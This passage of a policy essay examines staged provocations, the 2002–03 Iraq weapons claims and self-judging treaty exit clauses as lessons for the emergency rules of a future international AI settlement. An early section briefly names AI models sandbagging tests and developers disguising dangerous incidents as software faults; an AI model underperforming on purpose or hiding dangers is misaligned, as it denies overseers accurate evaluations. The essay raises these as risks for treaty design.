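If the courts have the facts right, the provocation failed only because North Korea did not attack. If it had, even a strict trigger such as "an armed attack by another state" would have been met, with real wreckage and casualties. No court ruled on who had ordered the flights, or why, until twenty months after they took place. North Korea had blamed Seoul at once, but few people outside the country would have taken its word. The South Korean courts could compel witnesses and try a president who had already lost office. No international body could do that to a sitting government, so the parties to an AI settlement should expect to learn less, and later.

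### The same tactics under an AI settlement

An enforcer with access to data centres could cause a malfunction and blame a rogue model. It would be safer for the enforcer to leave open a security flaw its inspectors knew about, because somebody else would probably exploit it sooner or later and the attack would be real. A settlement could make this harder by requiring inspectors to record each fault they find and tell the site's owner within a few days.

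The enforcer could also provoke a member by demanding increasingly intrusive inspections until the member refused to admit inspectors, then cite the refusal as a sign of secret training. Relabelling a harmless event would be even easier, since anyone can describe an ordinary outage, or a high score from unusually good test software, as evidence of a dangerous new system.

The party that invokes an emergency clause may not be the one that caused the emergency. Finke warns that some actors may spend resources on keeping the limits in place, and a country that is behind might cause incidents to prolong a pause while it catches up. Investigators should therefore ask who gains from a longer pause as well as who gains from an override.

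Developers have the strongest reasons to hide a danger. A company that reports a serious incident may have to stop work, but it can carry on if it calls the incident a software fault. Tests can also miss a danger if a model performs below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public until a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. A hidden AI model emits nothing that can be detected from abroad in this way, so other countries may have no sign of it until someone uses it. They have to rely on inspections and whistleblowers instead.

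Measures against staging can make hiding easier. If the parties demand more proof before they act, a developer with something to conceal gains time.

### Safeguards and their limits

Evidence custody means controlling who holds the records and who could have altered them, which is especially important when the invoker creates the records. In July 2026 South Korea's Supreme Court upheld a sentence against Yoon for, among other things, falsifying the martial law proclamation to cover up the missing cabinet deliberation and later destroying it, according to WFTV's *South Korea’s top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*. Developers and inspectors could lodge sealed copies of their logs with several parties every day, before anyone knows which entries will matter. But custody can only show that nobody changed a record afterwards. An unaltered recording of the Gleiwitz broadcast would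 have captured a man speaking Polish on a German station without showing that the Germans had staged it.

Requiring several independent sources helps against a forged report, and might have prevented the strikes after the Gulf of Tonkin, but it doesn't help against a staged event, because honest observers will confirm that the event happened. Suppose that in a given month there is a 1% chance of a genuine attack and a 0.5% chance of a staged one that looks identical. Once perfect sources confirm that an attack took place, the chance that it was genuine is 1 / (1 + 0.5), or about 67%, no matter how many more sources of the same kind confirm it.

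Evidence about who caused an attack can help distinguish a genuine attack from a staged one. Suppose the odds that an attack was genuine start at 2 to 1, and an investigation clears the party invoking the emergency clause after 90% of genuine attacks and 30% of staged ones. If it does clear that party, the odds rise to 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. This is the reason to require attribution, a finding on who caused the event, before anyone declares an emergency.

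However, attribution can take months and sometimes never succeeds. The parties could require it only for powers that depend on who was responsible, such as an override in response to a rival's alleged attack, or force against a named state. They could shut down a model that is attacking hospitals without knowing who released it. The inquiry should also cover the invoker's own conduct over the preceding months, because an inquiry into the events of 3 December alone would have missed the drones.

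### Barring those who contributed

International law already bars a state from excusing a broken obligation by citing an emergency it helped create. The rule is in Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. A state may plead necessity only if breaking the obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and if the breach did not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owed the obligation or of the international community. Even then, the plea fails if the state "has contributed to the situation of necessity".

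The International Court of Justice applied this rule in 1997. Hungary had abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube, citing environmental danger. The court found no imminent peril, and added that Hungary had in any case helped to bring the situation about "by act or omission". The rule would therefore cover an enforcer that knowingly left a fault open.

It is hard to decide how much contribution counts. Under the commission's commentary, it must be "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral". Two arbitration tribunals applied the rule to Argentina's economic collapse of 2001. The tribunal in *CMS v. Argentina* (2005) held that the government's own policies had contributed substantially, while the one in *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006) found no serious evidence that they had.

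A rule that bars members from invoking an emergency they helped cause would be harder to apply to AI, because every country with a large AI industry has contributed to the general danger. A broad rule would disqualify all the members able to respond. The drafters should limit the rule to members that contributed to the particular event the invoker cites. They should also write it into the crisis clause, since Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility governs the general plea of necessity and may not apply to a treaty clause with its own conditions.

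Refusing all emergency powers could be the wrong response when a provocation has succeeded in causing an emergency. If North Korea had attacked, South Koreans would have needed defending whatever their president had done. A settlement could instead bar any member that helped cause the emergency from holding or benefiting from the powers, and give them to another member. This would remove most of the motive for a provocation, unless the barred member could count on the powers going to an ally.

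## The claims about Iraqi weapons in 2002 and 2003

The American and British governments justified the invasion of Iraq in March 2003 with claims about hidden weapons rather than a staged event. UN inspectors were in Iraq checking those claims until the day before the war. They could report their findings but could not decide whether those findings justified an invasion, and the Security Council had deliberately left open who could. An AI settlement with good inspectors and a vague crisis clause might break down in the same way.

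### From the estimate to the invasion

In September 2002 several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by US intelligence agencies, on Iraq's weapons. The agencies had never produced one devoted to that subject, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of a 2004 Senate report. They finished the requested estimate in about three weeks.

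US intelligence agencies judged in the National Intelligence Council's *Key Judgments* (2002) that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. They also admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's weapons programmes. The secret text opened with "We judge that Iraq has continued" those programmes, but the public version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), left out "We judge that". The CIA published it a week before Congress authorised President Bush to use force.

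On 8 November 2002 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm. Inspectors returned on 27 November after four years away. Hans Blix led UNMOVIC, the UN commission responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and Mohamed ElBaradei led the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which covered nuclear work. On 7 December Iraq declared that it had no banned weapons. According to the Iraq Inquiry (2016), the British investigation chaired by John Chilcot, the US government then concluded that Iraq would not comply before the inspectors had properly begun their work.

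Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American evidence to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. Nine days later Blix reported that more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites had found only a few empty chemical munitions, according to ReliefWeb's *No illicit weapons found so far but more 'credible' proof from Iraq*. UN News (2003) reported that the IAEA had carried out 139 inspections in its first two months. On 7 March ElBaradei said he had no indication that Iraq had resumed nuclear work. Blix said that Iraq was cooperating more and that verifying its disarmament would take "not years, nor weeks, but months", in the words of the United Nations summary.

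The inspectors left on 18 March. Blix presented his plan for the remaining work to the Council the next day, the day the war began, and the Council took no decision on it, as Blix (2003) recalled in a briefing that April.

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country with more than a thousand staff. In its final report of September 2004, the group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart its nuclear programme. It also thought that President Saddam Hussein had wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended.

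### Tubes, uranium and mobile laboratories

Iraq had tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. Most US agencies thought they were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium for bombs, and counted them among the "compelling evidence" of a revived nuclear programme. The Energy Department, which employed the government's centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were probably not part of one. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought they were far more likely to be for artillery rockets, partly because Iraq had made little effort to keep the purchases secret.

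A majority of agencies had outvoted the one that knew most about centrifuges. The public version mentioned only that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, and left out that these included the centrifuge experts. Powell did tell the Council that experts disagreed. On 7 March ElBaradei reported that the tubes were unsuitable for centrifuges, according to The Independent, and the Iraq Survey Group later accepted that Iraq had wanted them for rockets.

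The uranium claim rested partly on a forgery. The estimate cited a foreign government's report that Niger might send Iraq up to 500 tons of yellowcake, a refined form of uranium, though the agencies didn't know the status of the deal. The State Department's bureau called claims that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". In October 2002 the CIA persuaded the White House to drop the subject from a presidential speech, but Bush made the claim in his State of the Union address in January 2003, attributing it to the British government.

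In October, the US embassy in Rome had obtained documents about the supposed sale, but Washington gave copies to the IAEA only in February. Dawn's *ElBaradei debunks proof against Iraq as fake* reported the agency's conclusion that they were "not authentic", which took about a month to reach. One letter carried the signature of a minister who had left office more than ten years before its date. Britain maintained that it had separate intelligence about an Iraqi visit to Niger in 1999, and the Butler review, a 2004 British inquiry, accepted this as a sound basis for claiming that Iraq had sought uranium. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991.

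The agencies were most confident about the mobile laboratories, although the evidence for them was probably the weakest. The estimate stated as fact that Iraq had mobile plants for making biological weapons. Most of the detail came from an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named "Curveball", who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence passed on about 100 reports from him but would not let the Americans question him.

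The Robb–Silberman commission, which Bush appointed to study the failure, found that the only American intelligence official to meet Curveball before the war had doubted his reliability. A CIA division chief said he had passed on a German warning that Curveball might be a fabricator, but the agency's leaders denied receiving it. Satellite images showed a wall where Curveball had described trucks driving into a building. Some analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put it up temporarily to deceive them.

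Powell presented Curveball to the Council as an eyewitness and cited three supporting sources. US military intelligence had already labelled one of the three a fabricator. Blix's inspectors examined several suspected vehicles and found harmless equipment, such as seed processors, and no banned activity, as Shourie (2003) reported in *No evidence that Iraq hiding banned weapons*. When American forces seized two suspicious trailers after the invasion, the CIA at first called them biological weapons plants, but the Iraq Survey Group concluded that they almost certainly made hydrogen for weather balloons. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had lied.

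### Proving that weapons do not exist

The governments had good reasons to be suspicious. Before 1991 Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme that IAEA inspectors missed while visiting its declared sites. Until 1995 it denied having made biological weapons, and it had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens. In 1991 it secretly destroyed many weapons without inspectors present or full records, which made its later denials harder to believe. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam also wanted Iran to think that he might still be dangerous.

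How much a fruitless search should reassure people depends on how likely it was to find something. Suppose an analyst starts out 90% sure that Iraq has weapons, and thinks a round of inspections would find them half the time if they existed. After one round finds nothing, the probability is:

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.82, or 82%

After three independent rounds, the probability is about 53%. But if the analyst believes that Iraq hides its weapons so well that each round has a 95% chance of missing them, the probability is still about 89%. Both calculations are correct, so any error is in the analyst's belief about concealment.

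British intelligence made roughly this error. The Iraq Inquiry found that the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for British ministers, attributed the lack of evidence to Iraq's skill at deception. Neither the committee nor policymakers examined the possibility that Iraq had no weapons. Nobody asked the committee to review its judgements after September 2002, and it did not propose a review. The Inquiry thought that Blix's report of 7 March 2003 should certainly have prompted one.

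Tips from the accusers offered a better test of the claims. Resolution 1441 asked states to recommend sites to the inspectors. Blix later told the BBC that intelligence agencies had sent his teams to many places, and that they had found something at only three, none of it related to weapons of mass destruction. An empty site is stronger evidence against a claim when the accuser chose the site, because the accuser expected something to be there. If a member of an AI settlement alleged a secret training run, inspectors could ask that member to name the buildings, and the member's record of right and wrong tips would help the others judge its next claim.

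### A trigger without a judge

Resolution 1441 defined its trigger in paragraph 4. Iraq would be in "further material breach" if it made false statements or omissions in its declaration and failed to comply and cooperate fully. The inspectors would report any failure, and the Council would "convene immediately" to "consider the situation". Paragraph 13 recalled that the Council had warned Iraq of "serious consequences". Observers widely understood this phrase to include armed force, according to the American Society of International Law's *Security Council Resolution 1441 on Iraq's Final Opportunity to Comply*.

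The drafters deliberately left open who would determine that a breach had occurred, and whether the Council had to vote before anyone used force. Jeremy Greenstock, Britain's ambassador to the UN, described the American position as "irreconcilable" with that of France and Russia, but the ambiguity allowed all three countries to vote for the same text.

Diplomats argued over "automaticity", the idea that a breach would by itself authorise war. The United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) summarises what each member said after the vote. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, said that the text had no "hidden triggers" and no automaticity, but that if the Council failed to act decisively after a further violation, nothing in the resolution would stop a state from defending itself or enforcing UN resolutions. Greenstock said that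 a further breach would return to the Council "for discussion". Mexico's ambassador said that force required the Council's prior and explicit authorisation. Syria voted in favour after the sponsors assured it that nobody would use the resolution as a pretext for an attack.

The case for acting without another vote relied on Resolution 678, which had authorised force against Iraq in 1990 over its invasion of Kuwait. A ceasefire followed in 1991 on condition that Iraq disarmed. Under the "revival" argument, a Council finding that Iraq was in material breach of the ceasefire revived the 1990 authorisation. Britain had relied on this argument in 1993 and 1998, according to the UK Human Rights Blog (2016). Resolution 1441 already declared Iraq to be in material breach, so Washington thought it needed no further decision. But the same resolution gave Iraq one more chance, and somebody had to decide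 whether Iraq had failed to take it.

### How the British government decided

Lord Goldsmith, the Attorney General, told Prime Minister Tony Blair in a draft of 14 January 2003 that Resolution 1441 alone would not authorise force. He then spoke to Greenstock and to American officials, who argued that no second resolution was necessary. On 7 March he advised that a second resolution was the safest course, but that there was a "reasonable case" for acting without one. That case would need hard evidence that Iraq was not complying, and the inspectors' views would be "highly significant".

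The head of the armed forces wanted a clearer answer, and on 13 March Goldsmith concluded that the "better view" was that war would be lawful. The next day, Goldsmith's office told Blair's office that the legal basis required strong evidence of a further breach and that this was "a judgement for the Prime Minister". Also on 14 March, President Chirac of France asked Blair whether the inspectors or the Security Council would decide if Saddam had cooperated, and Blair insisted that it must be the Council. On 15 March, Blair's office replied to Goldsmith's office that it was Blair's "unequivocal view" that Iraq was in further breach.

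This made Blair the declaring body. He had neither asked for nor received considered advice on the evidence, and the exchange of letters did not mention the inspectors' views. The Iraq Inquiry could not establish the precise grounds for his decision. The Cabinet approved the policy on 17 March without hearing about the letters, and the House of Commons voted for war the next day by 412 to 149.

Britain had abandoned its attempt to get a second resolution because it could not find the nine votes needed for a decision and France had threatened a veto. The government claimed to be upholding the Security Council's authority while knowing that most of the Council disagreed. Chilcot and his colleagues concluded that the government had undermined that authority.

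### Honest error or inflation

The official inquiries mostly found that the errors were honest. The Robb–Silberman commission called the US agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons but found no evidence that political pressure had changed those judgements. The Butler review found no deliberate distortion, though it concluded that the British government's public dossier had relied on the intelligence more heavily than was justified.

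In *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures* (2006), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the analysts' conclusions were plausible given how Iraq had behaved. Pressure from Washington cannot easily explain why intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had banned weapons. He thought better analysts would have been less certain but would probably not have reached the opposite conclusion. George Tenet, who ran the CIA, also defended the estimate in his *Statement by Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet* (2003), saying it was consistent with many years of earlier judgements.

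But the commission was not authorized to examine how politicians used the intelligence. The Senate Intelligence Committee examined this in its 2008 report on officials' public statements, which it approved by ten votes to five. It found that the intelligence generally supported what officials had said about chemical and biological weapons, although the officials often left out doubts and disagreements. The intelligence did not support their suggestions that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners, or that Saddam was ready to give terrorists weapons of mass destruction.

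Chaim Kaufmann, another political scientist, went further in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004). He argued that the administration had inflated the threat and that public debate failed to correct it, partly because the White House controlled which secret evidence the public saw. When a government releases an alarming claim but keeps the dissent secret, outsiders find the claim hard to rebut because the people who know about the dissent cannot legally discuss it.

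Some British evidence supports this reading. In March 2002 Foreign Secretary Jack Straw commented that a draft paper on four countries' weapons had to show why Iraq was an exceptional threat and did "not quite do this yet". Blair later wrote in the dossier's foreword that intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons, a stronger claim than the Joint Intelligence Committee had made. But the Iraq Inquiry did not question Blair's sincerity and found no evidence that his office had improperly influenced the dossier's text.

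Both readings are probably right about different things. Honest error explains well why so many governments believed Iraq had some chemical or biological weapons, but it is a much weaker explanation for the missing caveats, the alleged links with al-Qaeda and the failure to reconsider in March 2003, when inspectors had just discredited the Niger documents and contradicted the claim about the tubes. Officials who believed in the weapons may have thought exaggerating the evidence did no harm, because the invasion would prove them right.

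### What a binding decision would have changed

If Resolution 1441 had required an independent body to find a further material breach before anyone could use force, that body might well have found one. Iraq had missiles that exceeded the permitted range, though it was destroying them by March, and Blix told the Council that Iraq's recent steps did not amount to immediate cooperation. Straw pointed out that nobody on the Council claimed Iraq was fully complying. The trigger depended on cooperation, and Blair had said publicly in January that finding weapons was not necessary. The body could therefore have applied the trigger honestly and still authorised a war over weapons that did not exist.

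The result would probably have been different if the question had been whether Iraq had active weapons programmes that posed an imminent danger. The inspectors had no evidence of any, and would have asked for months more. Chilcot said when he presented his report that there had been "no imminent threat from Saddam Hussein" in March 2003, according to The Independent's *Chilcot report*. But waiting was also risky, because Iraq had admitted the inspectors under threat of invasion. Straw warned the UN Secretary-General that the military build-up "could not be maintained for ever", and Iraq might have stopped cooperating if the troops had gone home.

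A binding decision would probably not have stopped the United States. When Turkey's parliament refused on 1 March to let American troops attack from its territory, the United States changed its plans and invaded from the south. A stricter clause might also have meant no resolution and no inspections, because the US government had told Goldsmith that it would never have agreed to Resolution 1441 if the text had required a second resolution.

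Britain was easier to restrain than the United States. Its military chiefs wanted a clear statement that the war was lawful, and Blair needed the support of Parliament. Its embassy in Washington reported in early March that British difficulties were the only thing that might significantly affect the American timetable. The Iraq Inquiry thought that if the decision had been left to the Security Council, military action might have been postponed and possibly avoided. That seems plausible for Britain but optimistic for the United States, since Bush was unwilling to delay and had reportedly offered to look for another role for Britain if the Council did not pass the resolution.

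In an AI settlement, a state with its own chips and engineers would be in the same position as the United States was over Iraq. A ruling against the state could not physically stop it from resuming training, but would take away its claim to be enforcing the agreement. A member that relied on foreign chips or data centres would be easier to restrain, if its suppliers respected the ruling.

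## Treaty clauses that let a state judge its own emergency

Resolution 1441 left open who would decide whether Iraq had missed its final opportunity. Many treaties settle who decides in advance with a self-judging clause, which lets a state judge for itself whether an emergency exists. Such clauses are easy to abuse, but powerful states often refuse to sign anything stricter.

### How the wording works

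The best-known example is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty whose rules the World Trade Organization (WTO) now administers. Paragraph (b) lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to nuclear materials or to arms and military supplies, or is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

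The words "which it considers" make the clause self-judging. They clearly let a member judge whether its action is necessary, and they might also let it judge what its security interests are, or even whether an emergency exists.

Drafters can remove that doubt by leaving the judgment to the state or by setting an objective test. The USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, does not list qualifying circumstances, so a party only has to consider a measure necessary for its security. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights omits the words "it considers". It lets a state suspend some rights in a "public emergency threatening the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires.

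The annotated AI treaty's supreme-interest withdrawal clause, borrowed from arms control, lets a state leave altogether. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, had such a clause, which applied only to extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, has almost the same clause. Under both clauses, the withdrawing state must name the events, but nobody has the power to reject its reasons.

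### Russia – Traffic in Transit

For almost seventy years no trade tribunal had to interpret Article XXI. The first case concerned goods that travelled by road and rail from Ukraine through Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Between 2014 and 2016 Russia required this traffic to enter from Belarus, with special seals and registration cards, and banned some goods outright. Ukraine complained to the WTO in September 2016, and a panel reported in April 2019. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reprints much of the ruling.

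Rather than argue that its restrictions complied with trade rules, Russia claimed that Article XXI was wholly self-judging, so the panel had no jurisdiction to go further once Russia had invoked it. The United States, a third party, agreed that the panel could not rule on the matter, arguing that there were no legal criteria for judging how a state assesses its own security.

The panel first considered whether "which it considers" extends to the three headings. The grammar allowed that reading, but the headings are there to limit a member's discretion, and they could not do so if each member decided for itself whether they applied. The panel reasoned that a war is a matter of objective fact, and so is any "other emergency" that the clause lists alongside it.

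The drafting history supported this. The United States had proposed the clause, and in 1947 its delegate warned that an exception for any measure relating to a member's security "would permit anything under the sun". He said the drafters had in mind situations like the United States' just before it entered the Second World War, when it already had to control its trade.

The panel then defined an emergency in international relations as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic quarrels don't count unless they also affect defence or public order. Russia described its emergency only through a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country, refugees and sanctions, and said it could not disclose more. The panel still found an emergency, because the UN General Assembly had recognised an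 armed conflict and several countries had imposed sanctions on Russia.

The panel applied a much lighter test to the restrictions, based on the general duty to apply treaties in good faith. A state must describe its security interests clearly enough to show that they are genuine, and it must give more detail the further the emergency is from armed conflict. Its measures must also be plausibly connected to those interests. This emergency was close to war, so the panel accepted Russia's vague account as "minimally satisfactory". It also found the restrictions closely enough related to the conflict for a security purpose to be plausible. The panel left Russia to decide whether they were necessary.

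Russia therefore won the case, although the panel rejected its argument that nobody could review its claim. Both governments welcomed the ruling, and neither appealed. The United States called the ruling "seriously flawed", partly because the panel had made Russia's case on Russia's behalf. That complaint seems fair, since a state has little reason to produce evidence if the tribunal will find it instead.

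A more serious weakness of the ruling as a model for an AI settlement is that the panel treated responsibility for the emergency as irrelevant. Russia had seized Crimea in 2014, yet it could rely on the resulting conflict to excuse its trade restrictions. Under the same test, a state could sabotage a rival, provoke it into secret AI training, and then cite that training to justify an override.

### Later cases and the American refusal

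The next case arose after Saudi Arabia cut all ties with Qatar in June 2017 and accused it of supporting terrorism. A pirate broadcaster in Saudi Arabia, beoutQ, then began showing sports channels that belonged to a Qatari company. Qatar complained that Saudi Arabia had kept local lawyers from representing the company and had failed to prosecute beoutQ. In 2020 a panel applied the test from the Russian case to an identically worded exception in the WTO's intellectual-property agreement.

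The panel found that an emergency existed, partly because Saudi Arabia had broken off relations. Japan had objected that this reasoning was circular because it lets a state cite its own reaction as proof of an emergency. The panel also considered other evidence, but much of it consisted of accusations by Saudi Arabia and its allies, and the panel took no position on whether those accusations were true. A member of an AI settlement could create a similar record by publicly accusing a rival and recalling its ambassador.

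The plausibility test had more effect in this case than in Russia's. The panel upheld the measure keeping lawyers away from the Qatari company because it fitted a policy of ending all contact with Qataris. It ruled against the refusal to prosecute beoutQ because a prosecution required no contact with any Qatari, and the piracy also harmed European football leagues. A panel applying even a weak test can catch a state that uses a real emergency to gain an unrelated advantage.

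In December 2022 panels found for the first time that no emergency existed. The United States had imposed duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium. It argued that an oversupply of steel was the emergency, according to Johnson's *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*. In the case brought by China, the panel concluded that the United States had not acted in a time of war or other emergency (WTO, 2022).

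Another panel examined an American rule that goods made in Hong Kong must carry the label "China". The United States had introduced the rule after Beijing imposed a national security law on the territory. The panel saw evidence of serious concern about human rights, but not of a breakdown in relations. Chaisse and Olaoye (2023) explain in *United States—Origin Marking Requirement* that the panel had no evidence that any WTO member had cut diplomatic or economic ties with China or Hong Kong. They doubt that stronger evidence about Hong Kong would have changed the result.

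The US government rejected all these rulings. The Office of the US Trade Representative said it would keep the metal duties and would "not cede decision-making over its essential security to WTO panels" (USTR 2022). The US also kept the labelling rule, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *WTO rejects US ‘Made in China’ labeling on Hong Kong goods*.

The following month, the American ambassador objected that the panels would let a state act only "when it is too late", even though deterrence and preparation are part of security (USTR, *Statements by the United States at the Meeting of the WTO Dispute*, 2023). The same objection applies to the South Korean court's demand for an actual crisis. But the 2019 definition already covers latent conflict and heightened tension, so a state could pass objective review without waiting for the first attack.

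She also argued that a state harmed by a security measure should bring a "non-violation" claim, a WTO procedure that lets a state seek compensation for lost trade without a ruling that the measure was illegal. The state that imposed the measure would keep its freedom to decide but would compensate others for the effects. That is reasonable for tariffs, but it would be hard to calculate what a country loses when its rival trains a much more powerful model.

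### Appeals that nobody can hear

In January 2023 the United States appealed the panel reports in the Section 232 metals disputes to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members. The United States had blocked new appointments for years, and the body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A panel's ruling cannot take effect during an appeal, so an "appeal into the void" suspends it for as long as the posts stay empty. Mondaq's *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232* concluded that the disputes were on hold indefinitely. Saudi Arabia had made the same kind of appeal in 2020 in a dispute with Qatar. The two countries later restored relations and settled the dispute in 2022.

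States that won a case could not simply retaliate. China had responded to the metal duties with its own, and a later panel ruled against China's duties, according to CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs*.

Little had changed by 2026. In February 2025 China challenged new tariffs that President Trump had imposed under a declared national emergency over fentanyl, and the United States again replied that the WTO could not review national security issues. By late September 2026 the United States had blocked the selection of appeal judges for the 100th time (Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). That month a WTO official said that 25 cases had been appealed to the body even though it had no judges to hear them, four of them in the past year, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).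 He added that many countries had chosen not to appeal so that rulings could take effect. In 2020 the EU, China and others had agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators.

One sentence in an AI settlement could avoid this problem by making the first ruling take effect immediately and stand unless an appeal body overturns it. A party that left the appeal body's posts empty would then lose its own chance to appeal.

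### The Greek case

Half a century earlier, the European Commission of Human Rights had examined an alleged emergency much more closely and found that it did not exist. The Commission heard cases under the European Convention and was unconnected with the EU's Commission. On 21 April 1967 a group of army officers seized power in Greece and suspended basic rights, relying on Article 15 of the Convention. Denmark, Norway and Sweden complained to the Commission that September, and the Netherlands soon joined them.

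The Greek government said it had prevented a Communist takeover and cited political instability and street disorder. The Commission required the government to prove that the danger was actual or imminent, affected the whole nation, threatened the organised life of the community, and was too serious for normal measures to control.

The Commission heard witnesses and examined each claim. It was not persuaded that a Communist takeover had been imminent, or that the strikes and demonstrations had been beyond the power of the police. In November 1969 a majority concluded that there had been no public emergency threatening the life of the nation. It also found that the regime had tortured prisoners.

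The WTO panels never examined an invoking state's claims this closely. They mostly asked how bad relations between two states had become, which a panel can judge from public records. The Commission in the Greek case had to find out whether an alleged plot was real. An accusation of secret AI training is more like the alleged plot, so a body judging it would need the power to question witnesses and inspect sites.

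The ruling did not restore anyone's rights. On 12 December 1969, as other governments prepared to suspend it, Greece left the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Convention, and gave notice that it was leaving the Convention too. It returned in 1974, after the regime collapsed. The Commission had taken more than two years to decide, about as long as the panel in the Russian case.

### North Korea leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty

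North Korea used the NPT's supreme-interest clause to escape an inspection. In early 1993 the IAEA suspected that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared, and demanded access to two sites. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, citing a joint American and South Korean military exercise and the agency's alleged bias.

The treaty required a withdrawing state to give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice, with a statement of the extraordinary events behind its decision. The United States, Britain and Russia, the treaty's depositaries, questioned whether North Korea's reasons qualified as extraordinary events, but they had no power to refuse the notice. In May the Security Council asked North Korea to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, after talks with the United States and one day before the notice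 expired. Under a deal the following year, it froze its reactors in return for fuel oil and the promise of two new reactors.

The notice period therefore gave diplomats time to find a compromise, which counts in favour of such clauses. But North Korea also learned that it could get concessions by threatening to leave.

The deal broke down in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, and on 10 January 2003 it announced it was leaving the treaty, this time citing American hostility and an IAEA resolution, as Finke notes. It claimed it had used up all but one day of its notice period in 1993, so its withdrawal would take effect the next day. Many governments rejected this reasoning, and some still consider North Korea bound by the treaty. Later treaty conferences avoided deciding whether it was still a member.

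The Security Council discussed North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 2003 but took no action. It imposed sanctions only in October 2006, after North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon. An AI settlement could at least prevent a state from resuming an old notice period by stating that a suspended notice lapses and that any new notice must run for the full period.

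### The United States leaves the ABM Treaty

On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice that the ABM Treaty required for withdrawal. The United States wanted to build defences that the treaty prohibited, and Bush said publicly that the treaty hindered protection against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks".

This probably did not amount to an extraordinary event. More countries were acquiring missiles, but that had been true for years, and the attacks Bush described had not happened. A tribunal applying the Greek conditions would probably have found no imminent danger. But the treaty's wording required only that the American government decide otherwise.

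Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia declared it was no longer bound by START II, a nuclear arms treaty that had never entered into force. On 15 June the United States broke ground on a missile-defence site in Alaska. American lawmakers challenged the withdrawal in court but failed.

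The United States used the clause openly and gave Russia time to respond. Russia could stay calm because its missiles could have overwhelmed any defence the United States was likely to build for many years. A country that expected its rival to gain a decisive lead in AI within six months would not have that reassurance.

### Why states want a way out

The strongest defence of self-judging clauses is Finke's starting point, that states might not join a treaty they cannot leave. He cites *Exit, No Exit* (2010), Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau's study of withdrawal terms. A government can't foresee how a long-term agreement will affect it, so the right to leave works like insurance.

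Suppose a state values mutual restraint on AI at 10 but thinks there is a 10% chance that staying in the treaty will one day cause a disastrous loss of 200. The expected loss is 20, so the state refuses to join. If it can leave after a notice period, the loss might fall to 40, for an expected loss of 4 and a net gain of 6.

However, every other member gets the same right to leave. If that lowers the value of the agreement from 10 to 5, the net gain shrinks to 1. With no notice period, the state could leave without loss, but a pause that any rival can end overnight may be worth almost nothing. The participation argument therefore supports having an exit, but it doesn't show that the exit should be quick or easy.

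Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may still be able to leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause if every party consents or if the parties meant to allow withdrawal. It can also cite a fundamental change of circumstances, but only one that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks this might apply if a country outside the agreement got a realistic chance to overtake the members. But anyone drafting an AI pause today would foresee that possibility, so the argument could easily fail. A state that badly wanted to leave would then have to stay or break the treaty.

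The second defence is that open withdrawal is better than secret breach, because other states learn of it and can prepare, as Russia could in 2001 when the United States gave notice that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, because of the threat from Russia. They could have stockpiled mines secretly instead. But five neighbours leaving within months of each other suggests how quickly states could abandon an AI pause once a state outside it seemed threatening enough.

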